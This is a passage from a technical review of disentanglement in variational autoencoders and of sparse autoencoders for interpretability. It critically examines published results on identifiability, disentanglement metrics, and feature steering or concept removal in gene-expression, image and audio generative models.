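Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, exploited this weakness. They trained several β-VAEs and picked the ones with the highest and lowest MIG. They then trained another network to change every image slightly, so that it would be easier to reconstruct from the low-MIG model's code and harder to reconstruct from the high-MIG model's code. The change depended only on the image's factors and was at most 0.1 per pixel on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, so the list of factors stayed the same. Finally, they trained new models on the altered images, with ten seeds per setting and as many latent dimensions as factors. The table shows the average MIG on Shapes3D.

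| Model | Original images | Altered images | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Every VAE lost most of its separation, while random noise of the same size did no harm. On dSprites the β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but noise alone lowered it to 0.14, so that result is less clear. PCL, which is not a VAE and learns from the order of images in a sequence, was unaffected on both datasets. The experiment shows that high scores on the standard datasets depend on a fortunate match between factors and directions of variance. It does not show how often natural images cause the same failure, because the researchers designed the change to cause it. Kalinin also warns that a code can line up with the latent axes without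 separating the physical factors.

### Labels, pairs and sparsity

More information about the data can remove the ambiguity. A code is identifiable if enough data would determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the order and sign of the dimensions. *DSReg* (2026) reviews the known ways to make a code identifiable and finds that they all rely on structure from outside the basic objective.

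Labels on the training images can help identify the latent axes that each carry one factor, even if the labels don't name the factors. Suppose the images come in two equally large labeled groups. In group A, factor x has a variance of 4 and factor y a variance of 1, and in group B the variances are reversed. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, its two dimensions have a correlation of −0.6 in group A and 0.6 in group B, which cancel when the groups are pooled. Only the original axes are uncorrelated in both groups, so the labels reveal the rotation. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives the general conditions, which come from earlier work by Hyvärinen and colleagues. The factors must be independent once the label is known, and the label must change their distributions enough. In the example, labels would not help if both variances doubled from one group to the other.

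If two images differ in a single factor, an aligned code changes in one dimension and a rotated code in two. For example, a change of 1 in x moves the aligned code by (1, 0) and the rotated one by (0.71, −0.71). The absolute changes sum to 1 for the aligned code and 1.41 for the rotated one, so penalising this sum favours alignment. SlowVAE applies a similar idea to successive video frames, in which few factors change at once. This makes its code identifiable in theory, but the proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find. On the altered Shapes3D images, its MIG fell from 0.53 to 0.13.

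**Sparsity.** *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) assumes that each latent component affects its own limited set of observed variables, and favours models with few such links. This could suit tabular data, but it suits dSprites less well because shape, size and orientation all affect the pixels around the same outline. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) combines labels with non-negative, sparse latents. Its proof that individual neurons match individual latents requires non-negative activations, a fixed variance within each class, a preference for small activations, and exactly as many neurons as latents. This last condition excludes superposition, where the latents outnumber the neurons.

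A more flexible prior is not enough to make each latent dimension carry one factor. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies binary data and decoders that apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of the latents. As the number of observed variables grows, the data determines the decoder almost exactly even if the prior is learned as well, but only up to a rotation of the latents.

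Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish whether repeated training gives the same code from whether that code matches the real factors. They prove that if a decoder nearly preserves distances, codes from different training runs are nearly the same up to rotation, reflection and shift. Independent component analysis can then find the rotation, provided that the factors are not Gaussian. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the assumption about distances excludes distorting functions like the percentile example. For the code to match the real factors, the process that generated the data must also nearly preserve distances.

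Nelson and colleagues report that a plain autoencoder followed by independent component analysis rivals some of the best specialised models on synthetic datasets. A VAE may be a worse starting point for this method, since its KL term pulls the code towards a Gaussian distribution, which has no preferred axes.

### What the disentangling objectives penalise

Most methods for training disentangled VAEs use no labels and add a penalty to the loss instead. Chen and colleagues made these penalties easier to compare by splitting the average KL term into three parts:

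average KL term = I + TC + M

I is the information that the code carries about the image. TC, the total correlation, measures how dependent the latent dimensions are on one another, and is zero when they are independent. M is the sum of the mismatches between each dimension's own distribution and the prior.

| Model | Loss besides the reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| VAE | I + TC + M |
| β-VAE | β(I + TC + M) |
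| FactorVAE | I + (1 + γ)TC + M |
| β-TC-VAE | αI + βTC + γM |
| DIP-VAE | I + TC + M + λ₁ΣC(i, j)² + λ₂Σ(C(j, j) − 1)² |

C is the covariance matrix of the latent dimensions, and the first sum in the last row runs over pairs of different dimensions. DIP-VAE therefore penalises correlation between dimensions and any variance other than 1. Version I applies this penalty to the means μ, and version II applies it to the sampled codes. FactorVAE estimates TC with a second network trained to detect dependence between the dimensions, while β-TC-VAE estimates it from the current batch of images.

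Rotation affects these penalties differently. If x and y are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, like the positions in dSprites, rotating the code by 45 degrees gives new dimensions that are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is near its maximum the other must be near zero. TC rises from 0 to 0.31 nats. M falls by the same amount, because their sum measures the mismatch between the whole code and a prior that is the same in every direction, and rotation doesn't change that mismatch.

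A β-VAE gives TC and M equal weight, so this part of its loss does not favour the aligned code. The model's tendency to align must come from the independent noise in the encoder. FactorVAE gives TC extra weight, as does β-TC-VAE when β exceeds γ, so both favour the aligned code. DIP-VAE's extra penalty is the same for both codes because it depends only on correlations and variances. If the code were exactly Gaussian, TC would be zero at every rotation, and none of the penalties could distinguish the right rotation from the others.

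### The effect of random seeds

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, including all the variants above, on seven datasets. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method, which gave more than 12,000 models. The choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent, so a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

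This variation would matter less if one could recognise the good runs without labels. The researchers found no consistent relationship between disentanglement and the reconstruction error, the KL term or an estimate of TC. They also found that settings that worked well on one dataset matched or beat a random choice in 80.7 per cent of trials on the same dataset with a new seed, but in only 59.3 per cent on a different dataset. Comparing individual dimensions across runs is harder still because their order and sign are arbitrary. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* matches dimensions across runs before combining the results.

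The penalties reduced correlations between the sampled latent dimensions. But for every method except DIP-VAE-I, stronger penalties generally increased the total correlation of the means, which researchers normally use as the code. Noise can hide a correlation between means. For example, if two means have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a variance of 0.01, adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each reduces the correlation to about 0.009.

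### Six architectures on five datasets

The enlarged study by Roy and colleagues is a smaller but more recent comparison. They trained six architectures on five datasets with three seeds each, 90 runs in total, and gave every model ten latent dimensions. The table shows average DCI disentanglement for every dataset except MPI3D, for which it shows MIG because inactive dimensions made DCI infinite.

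| Dataset | Standard VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE | DIP-VAE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.100 | 0.305 | 0.104 | 0.171 |
| Shapes3D | 0.669 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.867 |
| MPI3D (MIG) | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| SmallNORB | 0.268 | 0.223 | 0.243 | 0.227 |

No method ranked first on every dataset. The paper names FactorVAE as the best model on MPI3D, but in its results DIP-VAE-II ranks first and the standard VAE also ranks above FactorVAE. The VQ-VAE, the sixth architecture, ranked last on every dataset. DIP-VAE-II's score on Shapes3D comes from only two seeds because the third gave an infinite value.

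Roy and colleagues set all three weights of the fifth architecture, β-TC-VAE, to 1, which makes its loss the same as a standard VAE's, so they did not really test the method. The paper lists β-TC-VAE as the best model on SmallNORB, with a DCI of 0.268, but the standard VAE got the same score.

The duplicate still gives a measure of chance variation. On CelebA, the two versions of the same loss scored 0.099 and 0.081, a larger difference than that between the standard VAE and the β-VAE. The results therefore do not establish that the standard VAE is the best choice for CelebA. The test of FactorVAE was also weak, because the researchers lowered γ from the usual 40 to 10 when training was unstable. On dSprites, raising γ from 10 to 80 hardly changed anything.

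The β-VAE was much more sensitive to its setting, β. Roy and colleagues varied β on dSprites and measured DCI disentanglement and the average CES, which is how much the image changes when one latent dimension changes.

| β | DCI | CES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 8.115 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 7.033 |
| 4 | 0.471 | 4.759 |
| 8 | 0.384 | 3.673 |
| 16 | 0.573 | 3.067 |

CES fell at every step, while DCI rose overall but dropped between β = 4 and β = 8. Chance is a simpler explanation for this drop than the competition for capacity that Roy and colleagues propose. Each row comes from a single seed, and at β = 4 the sweep used the highest-scoring of the main experiment's three seeds, which ranged from 0.157 to 0.471. The overall rise is too large to explain this way, but it may not all be an improvement. DCI disentanglement can stay high when a code loses factors, and the paper does not report how well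 the codes in the sweep predicted the factors.

### The trade-off between CES and DCI

From results like these, Roy and colleagues conclude that improving disentanglement weakens a model's latent dimensions, and that this happened on all five datasets. Their correlations support the claim on only two of the four datasets where DCI was available. The correlation between CES and DCI was −0.947 on dSprites (p = 0.014) and −0.977 on Shapes3D (p = 0.023), but 0.184 on CelebA (p = 0.77) and 0.492 on SmallNORB (p = 0.40).

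Each correlation compares at most five architectures, two of which had the same loss. On dSprites, the correlation depends heavily on the β-VAE and weakens to −0.42 without it. The relationship is more robust on Shapes3D. The published value there can be reproduced only by leaving out DIP-VAE-II, but including that model's two valid seeds still gives −0.92.

A code can also have a lower CES without having lost any information. In the three-pixel decoder, moving one unit along x changes the image by √50 ≈ 7.07, and moving one unit along y changes it by √3 ≈ 1.73, so the average is 4.40. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes these distances to 5.52 and 4.74, which average 5.13. The aligned code's CES is 14 per cent lower, although both codes hold the same information and can produce the same images. Separating a strong factor from a weak one lowers the average distance even though the sum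 of the squared distances stays the same. Part of the trade-off may therefore come from how CES averages the dimensions.

The rest probably reflects a real loss of information under a stronger KL term. Reporting reconstruction error and accuracy for each factor alongside CES would help separate the two effects.

### Whether the β-VAE ran out of dimensions

Roy and colleagues attribute the β-VAE's mixed results to its capacity. They argue that a stronger KL term deactivates latent dimensions, which is harmless when the model has many spare dimensions but damaging when the number of factors approaches the number of dimensions. They therefore recommend using many more dimensions than factors. The table compares this explanation with their results. A dimension counts as active if its CES exceeds 1, and the change is the β-VAE's score minus the standard VAE's.

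| Dataset | Factors | Active dimensions in the β-VAE | Change in score | CES of the standard VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 10 | +0.205 | 8.2 |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 10 | +0.136 | 22.8 |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 7 | −0.045 | 3.4 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 8 | −0.036 (MIG) | 4.7 |
| CelebA | 10 | 10 | −0.012 | 15.9 |

Results on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, contradict the explanation. SmallNORB has five factors, like dSprites, yet the β-VAE did worse on it than the standard VAE. By the paper's count, the β-VAE kept seven active dimensions for SmallNORB's five factors and eight for MPI3D's seven, so neither model had too few dimensions.

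The count of active dimensions is unreliable. Some of the ten dimensions counted as active in the β-VAE on dSprites had a KL term near zero, so the true numbers could be lower. The cutoff of 1 is also stricter for datasets where each change affects the pixels less, such as SmallNORB and MPI3D.

Inactive dimensions can also affect scores calculated from the means. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) trained a β-VAE with 128 latent dimensions on dSprites, of which 118 became inactive. The means of those 118 dimensions still predicted the shape with 53.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, and also contained information about the other factors. The usual ten-dimensional β-VAE did not show this effect. Following the advice to add many spare dimensions could therefore leave traces of several factors in dimensions that look unused.

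The strength of each factor's effect on the image may explain the results better than the number of dimensions. As in Kalinin's calculation, multiplying the KL weight by four could suppress weak factors even when dimensions are free. SmallNORB and MPI3D had the lowest CES in the standard VAE, and the β-VAE lost the most on these two datasets. CelebA does not fit this pattern as well, but its loss was small enough to be due to chance.

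The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the β-VAE has too few dimensions, increasing the number from 10 to 20 at the same β should improve its results on SmallNORB and MPI3D. If the KL term is suppressing weak factors, extra dimensions should make little difference and a lower β should help. Roy and colleagues mention larger codes as future work but did not train any.

### Independence when there are too few dimensions

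If a code has fewer dimensions than there are factors, penalizing dependence between dimensions cannot give each factor its own dimension. With two latent dimensions and three factors, at least one dimension must encode two factors or the code must lose one. Total correlation (TC) measures only the dependence between dimensions, not how many factors share a single dimension.

For example, suppose a model has two latent dimensions, and its data vary independently in shape, size and position, each of which has two values. One dimension can encode both shape and size, using four levels, while the other encodes position. The dimensions are then independent, so their total correlation (TC) is zero, even though the first is polysemantic. TC is also zero if the model drops size and gives shape and position one dimension each. The TC penalty is therefore the same for both codes, and the rest of the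 loss determines which one the model learns.

Superposition raises TC. The earlier code gives a heart, a square and an ellipse three directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose each shape appears alone and equally often. The first dimension shows whether the shape is a heart, and the second is always zero for a heart, so the dimensions depend on each other and TC is 0.64 nats. Encoding the shapes as three levels of one dimension would reduce TC to zero, so a strong penalty on TC can replace superposition with merging. DIP-VAE's penalty would not discourage the superposed code, whose dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

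The same limitation applies when the model has spare dimensions. Encoding shape and size together in one dimension and leaving another unused gives a total correlation (TC) of zero, as does encoding them in separate dimensions.

### Rewarding entropy

Shi proposes a different addition to the VAE loss, which encourages each latent dimension to have high entropy, meaning that its values are widely and evenly spread. The loss is

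reconstruction error + β × KL term + γΣ(δ − H(j))

where H(j) is the entropy of dimension j over the whole dataset and δ is a target. The argument is that a code's entropy limits how much information it can carry about the factors, so raising the entropy creates room for more. In the main experiments, γ and δ were both 1.

In the printed formula, the target has no effect on training, because γδ is a constant and does not change the gradient. The loss therefore rewards entropy without limit. Shi also tested variants described as having a lower bound on entropy, and these gave different results, so the program must apply the target in a way the formula does not show.

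Entropy is also a poor measure of how much information a dimension carries. A dimension can gain entropy just by increasing its scale. Repeating the earlier derivation of the unit second moment condition with the new term gives

E[μ²] + E[σ²] = 1 + γ/β

which is 2 when β = 1 and 1.25 when β = 4. In Shi's models with the entropy term but no lower bound, the variance of μ averaged 2.04 and 1.22 over the five active dimensions, very close to these values. Shi reports the higher variances as a gain in encoding capacity of 43 per cent over the standard VAE and 17 per cent over the β-VAE. A change of scale that the decoder can undo would produce much the same numbers without adding any information.

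The other results are mixed. With β = 1, the entropy term reduced the reconstruction error by 38 per cent, but adding the lower bound raised it to 4 per cent above the standard VAE's. With β = 4, the four variants' errors ranged from 4 per cent below the β-VAE's to 56 per cent above it. The FactorVAE score rose from 0.847 to 0.891 with β = 4 but fell from 0.745 to 0.712 with β = 1. Shi reports only the best of ten seeds, so these figures don't show how the method typically performs.

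None of this shows that the method makes dimensions less polysemantic, and Shi did not calculate DCI. The strongest counterexample is the dimension that encoded both shape and size, because the entropy term rewards this kind of merging.

Shi also uses entropy to decide which dimensions to remove while training a classifier on the code. On MNIST, this reduced the classifier's input from ten dimensions to two while keeping accuracy above 90 per cent. But among distributions with the same variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a dimension of pure noise can rank above one that cleanly separates two shapes. In Shi's β-VAE on dSprites, five of the ten dimensions were inactive, yet the estimated entropies of all ten lay between 4.96 and 5.22. Ranking dimensions by the information they carry about the image would avoid this problem, but it would not distinguish a dimension that carries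 one detailed factor from one that carries several simple factors.

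## Separating superposed factors after training

One can separate a trained model's factors without changing the model by rewriting its activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to produce this list. Ideally, each number corresponds to one factor.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be a vector of d activations from the generative model, such as the latent means for one image. The SAE has n features, where n is usually much larger than d. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

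z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)  ĥ = Dz + b

Column i of the matrix D is the direction of feature i, and b and c are learned constants. The directions normally have length 1. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping most of the numbers in z at zero, which it can do in two ways.

An L1 penalty adds λΣz(i) to the loss. It removes features that contribute little, but it also shrinks the values of useful ones. If the input is a single feature at strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. TopK avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest values in z and setting the others to zero. But it gives a plain background as many features as a crowded scene, so the BatchTopK variant sets only the average number of active features over a batch.

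If the dictionary size n is small, a feature may have to combine several factors, while a large dictionary may contain several features for the same factor, or dead features that never activate. Many training procedures add a loss term to revive dead features, which measures how well those features alone could reproduce the remaining error.

To ablate a feature in a trained SAE, one encodes h, sets the feature to zero, decodes the result and adds back the original error h − ĥ. Only the feature's contribution changes. To strengthen a feature, one can add its direction to h.

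### Latent codes and hidden layers

An SAE assumes that factors add up along fixed directions and that few are active at once. The latent code of a VAE trained on dSprites fits the second assumption poorly, because every factor is present in every image.

Suppose two latent dimensions already encode horizontal and vertical position separately, with both uniform between −1 and 1. An SAE needs two features per axis, because its activations cannot be negative. With these four features, the activations add up to 1.00 on average. Turning all four directions by 45 degrees lowers the sum to 0.94. With a very large dictionary it falls towards 0.77, because each position can then have a feature that points straight at it from the centre. **An L1 penalty can therefore make an SAE mix factors that the latent code had already separated.**

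Merging causes a different problem. In the earlier code that ran from small square through large square and large heart to small heart, an SAE could use one feature for negative values and another for positive ones. That would separate squares from hearts, but size would appear only as the strength of the active feature, which would be greater for small shapes than for large ones.

Hidden layers usually suit SAEs better because these layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In an image generator, researchers normally treat the activations at each location as a separate training example. They also have to choose which layer and denoising steps to use, and whether to use the layer's full activations or only what one block adds to them.

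### When the decomposition is unique

Suppose two different lists, z and z′, each have at most k active features and produce the same h. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the decoder maps it to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. A space of d dimensions has at most d linearly independent directions, so h is guaranteed to determine the list only if k ≤ d/2.

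The directions must also be distinct enough for a practical method to find the answer. A standard result from compressed sensing guarantees that minimising the L1 penalty recovers the right features when

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Both conditions assume that the directions are known. An SAE has to learn them too, so the data must also contain enough different combinations of features.

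The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier two-dimensional code, a heart, a square and an ellipse have directions 120 degrees apart, so the first condition covers only one shape at a time. A heart and a square together give (0.5, 0.87), and so would an ellipse with a strength of −1. Strengths cannot be negative, so the heart and the square are the only answer with two shapes or fewer.

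An SAE still fails to find this answer in some scenes, because its encoder has only one layer. To indicate a heart at full strength, the encoder's weighted sum would need the same value for a heart alone, a heart with a square and a heart with an ellipse. The codes for these three scenes do not lie on a line, so the sum would have to be constant everywhere, and the encoder would indicate a heart in every scene. A slower method that searches for the best z for each input would succeed.

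### Schuster's study of gene expression

In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) tested SAEs on simulated data with known causes and then on models of real cells. The simulation starts with 100 hidden programmes, each representing a group of genes that a cell regulates together. A batch effect, representing technical noise, shifts the programmes, and the cell's type switches each one on or off. The simulation includes 20,000 genes, and each gene's activity is the sum of the active programmes connected to it.

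Schuster trained autoencoders on the gene counts and SAEs on their latent codes. In the best cases, the SAEs recovered the gene counts and their immediate causes (the programmes after switching) almost perfectly. They did not recover the original programmes as individual features. The table compares the SAEs with three simpler methods, PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), on a 150-dimensional code. Each entry is the highest correlation between a variable and any single component or feature, and the SAE column averages results over four dictionary sizes.

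| Variable | PCA | ICA | SVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes after switching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Programmes with batch effect | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Original programmes | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Cell-type switches | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| Batch effects | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Schuster concludes that SAEs were not significantly better than the other methods at identifying the variables. The comparison slightly favours SAEs, because each variable can be matched against thousands of SAE features but far fewer components from the other methods. If the negative entries are the correlations with the largest absolute value, SAEs do much better only on the cell-type switches.

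No method could have recovered the original programmes completely, because about 70 per cent of them are inactive in each cell type and an inactive programme has no effect on the gene counts. The highest possible correlation for a typical programme is therefore about √0.3 ≈ 0.55. ICA came close to this limit with 0.50, but the SAEs reached only 0.19, so they missed much of what could be recovered.

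Schuster also checked the genes associated with each feature against the true connections, and reports that 75 to 95 per cent of them could be recovered, depending on the threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the loosest threshold a feature is associated with about 80 per cent of all genes, so it would cover about 80 per cent of any programme's genes by chance.

### Thousands of features from twenty dimensions

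For real cells, Schuster used multiDGD, a generative model that represents each human bone marrow cell with 20 latent dimensions. Of the SAE's 10,000 features, 5,318 were live, and an average of 185.7 were active in each cell. That is 3.5 per cent of the live features, but more than nine times the number of latent dimensions.

With 186 active features, the code is far outside the range in which recovery is guaranteed to be unique. The first condition allows at most 10 active features. The second allows at most 2, because some pair among 5,318 directions in 20 dimensions must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.22. The strengths of the 186 features can change in at least 166 independent ways without changing the decoded code, so the code cannot determine those strengths. The 186 features are also not the sparsest description available, since at most 20 of them are needed to reproduce any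 code they produce together.

The steering experiments do not depend on uniqueness. Schuster found 44 features that were more active in the red blood cell line than elsewhere and whose activity increased at every stage from stem cell to mature cell. Schuster chose feature 2306 because maximising it in stem cells moved them furthest towards mature cells.

Maximising this feature in four cell types changed which genes the model predicted to be active. The changes involved oxygen and carbon dioxide transport in two of the cell types and the balance of calcium ions in others. Moving along the feature's direction therefore changes the decoder's output in a biologically sensible way. But Schuster selected the feature partly for this effect and did not compare it with a simpler direction, such as the average code of mature red cells minus that of stem cells. The experiment shows that the feature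 is useful for steering the model, but not that red cell development is a single factor or that feature 2306 is its only representation.

The automatic labels are also weak evidence that the features are monosemantic. Schuster's software linked 82 per cent of the live features to terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, with an average of 95.5 terms per labelled feature. Many terms overlap, so the number of separate functions per feature is smaller. Some links are probably accidental, because the software tested at least 2,499 terms and kept those with p-values below 0.01, a threshold that about 25 terms per feature could pass by chance.

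### Features in image generators

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can produce an image in a single denoising step. They chose four of the 11 transformer blocks that receive the text prompt and decomposed what each of the four adds to the activations. The dictionaries had 5,120 features for 1,280 dimensions, with 10 or 160 features active at each location.

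The sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were more specific than neurons. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues took images that strongly activated it and used CLIP, a network that compares images and text, to measure how similar the images were to one another. In one block, the average similarity was 0.76 for SAE features, 0.65 for neurons, 0.66 for the first 50 principal components and 0.57 for random images.

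To test causal effects, they generated pairs of images from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny, and transferred the features that differed most. They compared this with transferring neurons and with transferring all activations in the relevant region. For eight of nine types of edit, SAE features brought the image closer to the new prompt for the same amount of overall change. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes only moved it elsewhere. Transferring all the activations was also highly effective, so the main advantage of features is finer control.

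The side effects of suppressing a feature depended on the block. In the block that mostly controls colour and texture, strongly suppressing a feature changed pixels by an average of 125 where the feature was active and 27 where it was inactive. In the block that controls composition, the figures were 148 and 116. (The table's caption gives the two regions in the opposite order, but the text supports this reading.) Suppressing a composition feature therefore changes much of the image even when the feature is active in only one place.

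*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. One SAE was trained on a block important for styles and another on a block important for objects, using activations from 50 denoising steps. Each SAE had 20,480 features for 1,280-dimensional activations, with about 32 features active at each location. For each concept, the method selected features that were much more active with the concept than without it. One feature per denoising step was enough to remove a style, while removing an object took 1.9 on average.

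| Concept removed | Images without the concept | Other concepts of the same kind kept | Concepts of the other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

The figures come from classifiers that label the generated images. Removing a style had few side effects, but after an object was removed, the classifier recognised the intended style in only 77 per cent of images. SalUn, a method that retrains the model's weights, removed slightly more objects (86.9 per cent) and kept the style in 99.6 per cent of images.

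These interventions are stronger than ablation because they multiply a feature by a negative number, which reverses its effect, instead of setting it to zero. So the results do not show how much of the concept would remain if the feature were absent. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron's unsupervised training can spread a concept over several features, and proposes supervised SAEs instead.

The features also depend on the SAE's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on 25 of the 50 styles, their method removed 99.8 per cent of those styles but only 51.0 per cent of the others.

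In *D-Scope*, the broadest comparison so far, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, varying the layer, the type of sparsity and how the inputs were prepared. One SAE explained 99.97 per cent of the variance in its inputs while using only 1.5 per cent of its features, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE's features cover many factors.

Xu and colleagues then tested 1,000 edits, such as making a table wooden. For each edit, they used a text query to find one feature and added its direction inside the target region. They compared this feature direction with a dense direction, the difference between the activations for the original and desired prompts. The table shows the best dictionary for each generator.

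| Generator | Gain in the target region, as a share of the dense direction's | Change outside the region, relative to the dense direction |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 86% | 12% more |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 78% | 7–9% less |
| SANA | 86% | 10% more |

A single feature can control a specific attribute quite well. But on two of the three generators, it produced less of the intended change than the dense direction and more change elsewhere. The dense direction has the advantage of being computed with an image generated from the desired prompt, which the feature search doesn't use.

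Each of these SAEs, unlike Schuster's, has far fewer active features than half its dimensions. The cosine condition is stricter and, even with the best possible arrangement of directions, allows at most 21 active features in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries and 18 in those for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Surkov and colleagues' version with 10 active features could satisfy it, but their preferred version with 160 could not, and neither could SAeUron with 32. Above this limit, recovery is no longer guaranteed, but it may still succeed.

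### Features in audio models

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with simpler methods on the music generator Ace-Step. It first used activation patching to find the layers that control musical concepts such as tempo, instruments and vocal gender. Two of the 24 layers that receive the text prompt accounted for most of the effect.

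The main score measures how much of a concept an intervention adds for a given amount of change to the rest of the music. SAE features scored 0.118. A mean-difference direction, calculated like the earlier concept vectors, scored 0.104 in the same two layers and 0.075 when applied to all layers. Using only those two layers therefore improved the score about twice as much as switching to SAE features. Both of the top scores have a reported uncertainty of 0.019, so it is unclear whether SAE features are better than the mean-difference direction in those layers.

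In a study, 32 participants rated how well each method added a concept without disrupting the music. They did not prefer the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which received 3.22 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the mean-difference direction. However, the SAE had the best automatic score for five of nine combinations of concepts, so it may be more useful when several properties must change together.

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to the latent codes of audio autoencoders, including a VAE, and trained linear models to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE features. Such a model can combine many features, so accurate predictions would not show that any one feature encodes pitch alone. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on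 the hidden layers of MusicGen, an autoregressive music model.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

SAEs trained with different random seeds can learn different features. For example, if an orientation is encoded as (cos θ, sin θ) and all angles are equally common, an SAE with eight evenly spaced directions has the same average loss however far the whole set is rotated, so the data don't favour any one rotation.

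Schuster trained the single-cell SAE with three seeds and found almost the same number of live features each time, about 5,340, but this does not show that the same features recurred. Testing that would require matching the features' directions across seeds and accounting for chance matches, which are very close in a low-dimensional space. Among 5,318 random directions in 20 dimensions, a direction and its nearest neighbor typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. Among 20,480 directions in 1,280 dimensions, the figure is about 0.11.

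Instability across seeds matters much more for claims about which factors a model represents than for steering. A feature that reliably changes one property of the output is useful for steering even if another seed would not have produced it.

**Large dictionaries can split a factor into several features.** This happens in the position example because an SAE with more directions can reach a lower penalty, even though there are still only two factors. In a small simulation, Schuster found that the number of TopK features per hidden variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary size. Splitting can be useful, as when "dog" divides into breeds. But it means that the number of live features does not measure the number of factors, and that other features may still represent a factor after one of its features is ablated.

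A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. Suppose a network represents "animal" along one direction and adds a perpendicular direction for "dog", both at strength 1. If each direction has its own feature, the activations for a dog add up to 2. If the dog feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent a dog by itself with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty on activations is lower, but the animal feature now responds to every animal except dogs, so ablating it would leave dogs in the image.

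Surkov and colleagues automatically labelled the features of one block and generated images from the prompts closest to each label. On average, the matching feature was active in 60 per cent of these images, compared with 6 per cent of images from random prompts. Absorption could explain why the feature was inactive in the rest, but so could inaccurate labels. Checking which other features are active in those images would help to distinguish the two explanations.

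**Factors that often occur together can share a feature.** By the same arithmetic, when glasses and grey hair are both present, two separate features have a total activation of 2, while one feature for the combination needs only 1.41. A combined feature reduces total activation even for independent factors that sometimes coincide, and the reduction grows with how often they do. A smaller dictionary has less room for such combinations, but it may have to merge factors for lack of space. Training data in which the factors vary separately is a better remedy.

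**Theory guarantees recovery only under strict conditions.** *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE with no L1 penalty and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. It proves that this SAE uniquely recovers the true factors when the factors are extremely rare, no two of their directions have a positive dot product, and the SAE has exactly as many features as there are factors, a number that is unknown in practice.

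When several factors are active, recovery can fail badly. In one example, three factors have directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because equal amounts of all three factors cancel. The rest comes from the SAE's simple encoder, since a method that searches for the sparsest non-negative answer would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

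Cui and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error whenever the superposed factors form a regular polygon. In the code for a heart, a square and an ellipse, if scenes with one shape are as common as scenes with two, making all the SAE's weights 10 per cent larger than the true directions lowers the average error from 0.125 to 0.10. With four features, one in each direction along the two axes, the error falls to zero, even though two axes cannot line up with three shapes. Their warning is therefore, if anything, too mild, because an SAE without a sparsity constraint can reconstruct a code perfectly and still have the wrong features.

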